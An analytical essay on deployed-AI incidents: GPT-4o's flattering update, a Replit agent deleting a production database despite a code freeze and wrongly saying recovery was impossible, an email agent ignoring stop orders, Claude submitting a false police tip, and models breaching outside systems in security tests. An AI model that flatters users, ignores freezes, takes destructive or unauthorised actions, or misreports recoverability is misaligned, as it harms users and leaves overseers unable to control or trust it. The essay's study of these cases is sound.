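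Nobody knows how much harm the update did. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) responded to a news story about people sent "spiraling" by conversations with a chatbot. But chatbots had reinforced some users' delusions before the update, so it is hard to say how much those few days added.

Learning from users was the main factor, but generality contributed. OpenAI wrote that it was seeing many more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Praising a plan to stop taking medication could do a great deal of harm, unlike praising a weak poem, and the developer of a translation program would not have had to consider that risk.

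OpenAI ended the problem quickly because it had kept the old version, which is ordinary engineering practice. Keeping that version could not have prevented the problem, and OpenAI's separate test stage did not prevent it either. The company had no measure of flattery and no rule that let testers' doubts block a release. It has since promised to introduce both. Restoring the old version was easy because everyone had the same model. If each user's copy had been learning separately, OpenAI would have had no single earlier version to return to.

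### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with an agent made by Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language and the agent wrote the program. By the end of nine days, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It then deleted the production database, which held the app's real data on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

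Lemkin discovered the loss himself and questioned the agent, which told him it could not restore the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he later found that Replit's rollback feature worked after all. The lasting harm was therefore mostly lost time and trust.

The agent's statement may have been a mistake, though many accounts call it a lie. SaaStr's own account notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. However, The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes.

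The agent also said that it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible explanation that may not match the process that led to the action.

The agent's breadth mattered most. It wrote the program, tested it and managed its data, so a mistake in one job could destroy the results of another. The length of the work is a less convincing explanation, even though the project had taken more than 100 hours. Lemkin had repeated his instruction, and the agent broke another freeze two days later in their first exchange of the day, before a long session could have weakened the instruction. There is no sign that learning played a part.

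This incident is the strongest case for ordinary engineering. Replit used one database for both development and real data, and Lemkin had not realised this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The company then separated the development database from the real one, and the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, according to Replit's documentation. With that arrangement, an agent could ignore a freeze in the same way and destroy only test data.

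However, separation would not have corrected the agent's false statement about recovery. A user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there, so a backup protects people only if they know they can use it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

### The lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, sorted email with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk.

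A screenshot on Willison's blog shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It carried on and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

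Yue said the real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the agent's context, and the summary left out her instruction. If she is right, this is a real case of an agent losing a prohibition and not just a useful fact, a failure that the experiments on long sessions did not directly test.

But Yue was not certain. She had earlier tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The software may have held them back until the current round of actions finished. Someone with the full log could check both points by reading the summary and seeing when each message reached the model.

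The amount of text mattered in this case, not the number of hours, because a large inbox can fill a context window in minutes. The weeks of success on the test inbox were also misleading, because that inbox was apparently too small to trigger a summary. More tests on it would have made Yue more confident without making the agent safer on the real inbox.

Afterwards, the agent saved a rule in its memory file to show its plan and get approval before acting. Learning in use could help here if the software reloads the file after every summary and the model follows the rule. An instruction given only in the conversation would be lost when the conversation is summarized.

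Read-only access would have been more reliable. It would have made this accident impossible, and an agent that only makes suggestions doesn't need to delete email. Yue called the accident a "rookie mistake". Read-only access wouldn't work for an agent whose job is to clear out an inbox, since it has to delete messages. Its software could instead require approval for each large batch of deletions, keep deleted messages in a folder for a month, and provide a stop button that works from a phone.

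### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups Claude's actions into four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

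In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form for tips from the public, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

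The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip therefore seems to have had no effect on the case. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person in the 81 days before Anthropic's warning.

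Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That does not describe the false tip very well, because Claude was free to choose its own task and completed it. A person would probably have understood that nobody should invent evidence about a murder to try out a form, but the instruction seems to have left this out.

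The agent's generality explains much of this. An agent working through random pages finds the same sort of boxes and buttons on a police tip form as on a newsletter sign-up, but submitting them has very different consequences. The person who set the task could not have listed every page on which pressing "submit" would be wrong. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that working for a long time or learning after release contributed.

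Anthropic could have prevented the tip with ordinary engineering, by using saved copies of the pages or blocking the agent from submitting forms. Cutting off live access has a similar effect. But these measures work only for tests. A customer who wants an agent to renew a parking permit needs it to submit a form on a real government website, so the agent has to recognise which forms it should leave alone or ask about.

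### When tests reach real systems

More serious incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's models gained access to systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and others during security tests, after staff had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

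McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that OpenAI's incident was mainly a failure of containment, and that outcomes still depend on the security basics of the past three decades. A source quoted in Fortune (2026) made a related objection to the phrase "going rogue", saying that Anthropic's agents were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do".

Anthropic at first also called its own cases closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it regards isolation as one of several necessary layers, because a model should behave well when another layer fails.

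These positions are compatible. Isolation can prevent the harm whatever the model's aims are, so it should be fixed first. But it does not make the model better behaved, and an agent that does useful work cannot stay isolated. The more kinds of work it does, the more systems it needs to access, and someone has to choose suitable permissions for each one.

That person may not be an engineer. Lemkin was using a product marketed as a way to make software without programming, and its customers could hardly have known to ask whether development and production shared a database. Even Yue, an expert on AI safety, gave her agent more access than it needed. Advice to follow good engineering practice therefore applies mostly to the companies that set the defaults.

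Incident reports probably also make permissions look more important than they are. Permissions are good at preventing database deletions, which people notice at once, but do little to prevent bad advice or subtly wrong reports, which people notice much less often. The flattering version of GPT-4o could have done all its harm with access only to the conversation.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

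An incident proves that a failure is possible and also gives testers something specific to look for. OpenAI decided to add tests for flattery after its update, and Anthropic built new tests from its security incidents, which its earlier tests had not anticipated.

To estimate how common a failure is, we would also need to know how many runs there were and what share of the failures became public. Ten reports could mean ten failures if people report every one, or 10,000 if they report one in a thousand. The share is probably higher for some users than for others. Lemkin documented his project publicly as it went along, and Yue's job made her accident news, while someone else who lost the same emails might have told only a few friends.

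News stories rarely cover agents' successes, and incident databases don't record them. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) includes one success alongside Yue's story. A consultant asked an agent to get some clothes picked up for dry cleaning. The agent arranged the collection by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm it, and told him when it was done.

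The number of incidents can rise even as agents become safer. Suppose agents do a million jobs in one year and cause harm in one of every 10,000, which makes 100 incidents. The next year they do 20 million jobs and cause harm in one of every 50,000. There are now 400 incidents, although each job is only a fifth as likely to cause harm.

Even when investigators have complete records, the rate depends on which runs they include. The security tests of 2026 show how much.

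| Records examined | With an incident | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's runs of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access | 9 | 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of security tests where a model might have reached the internet | 6 | About 141,000 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many other kinds of test and training | 7 | About 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

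The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because the institute counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations, while Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to their systems. Most of the difference between the second and third rows comes from adding records in which this kind of failure was unlikely or impossible. None of the three rates applies to everyday use, because all the incidents happened in security exercises that ran without the safeguards Anthropic normally adds to its released products. Anthropic's first search missed some relevant records, including those of the fourth incident.

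Errors in the accounts can affect any count of how serious incidents are. Goldman wrote that Yue's agent had deleted her "entire inbox", but the commands in the screenshot targeted older messages that were not on a list to keep. SaaStr describes Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters as orders to respect the freeze, whereas The Register reports them next to his complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the database.
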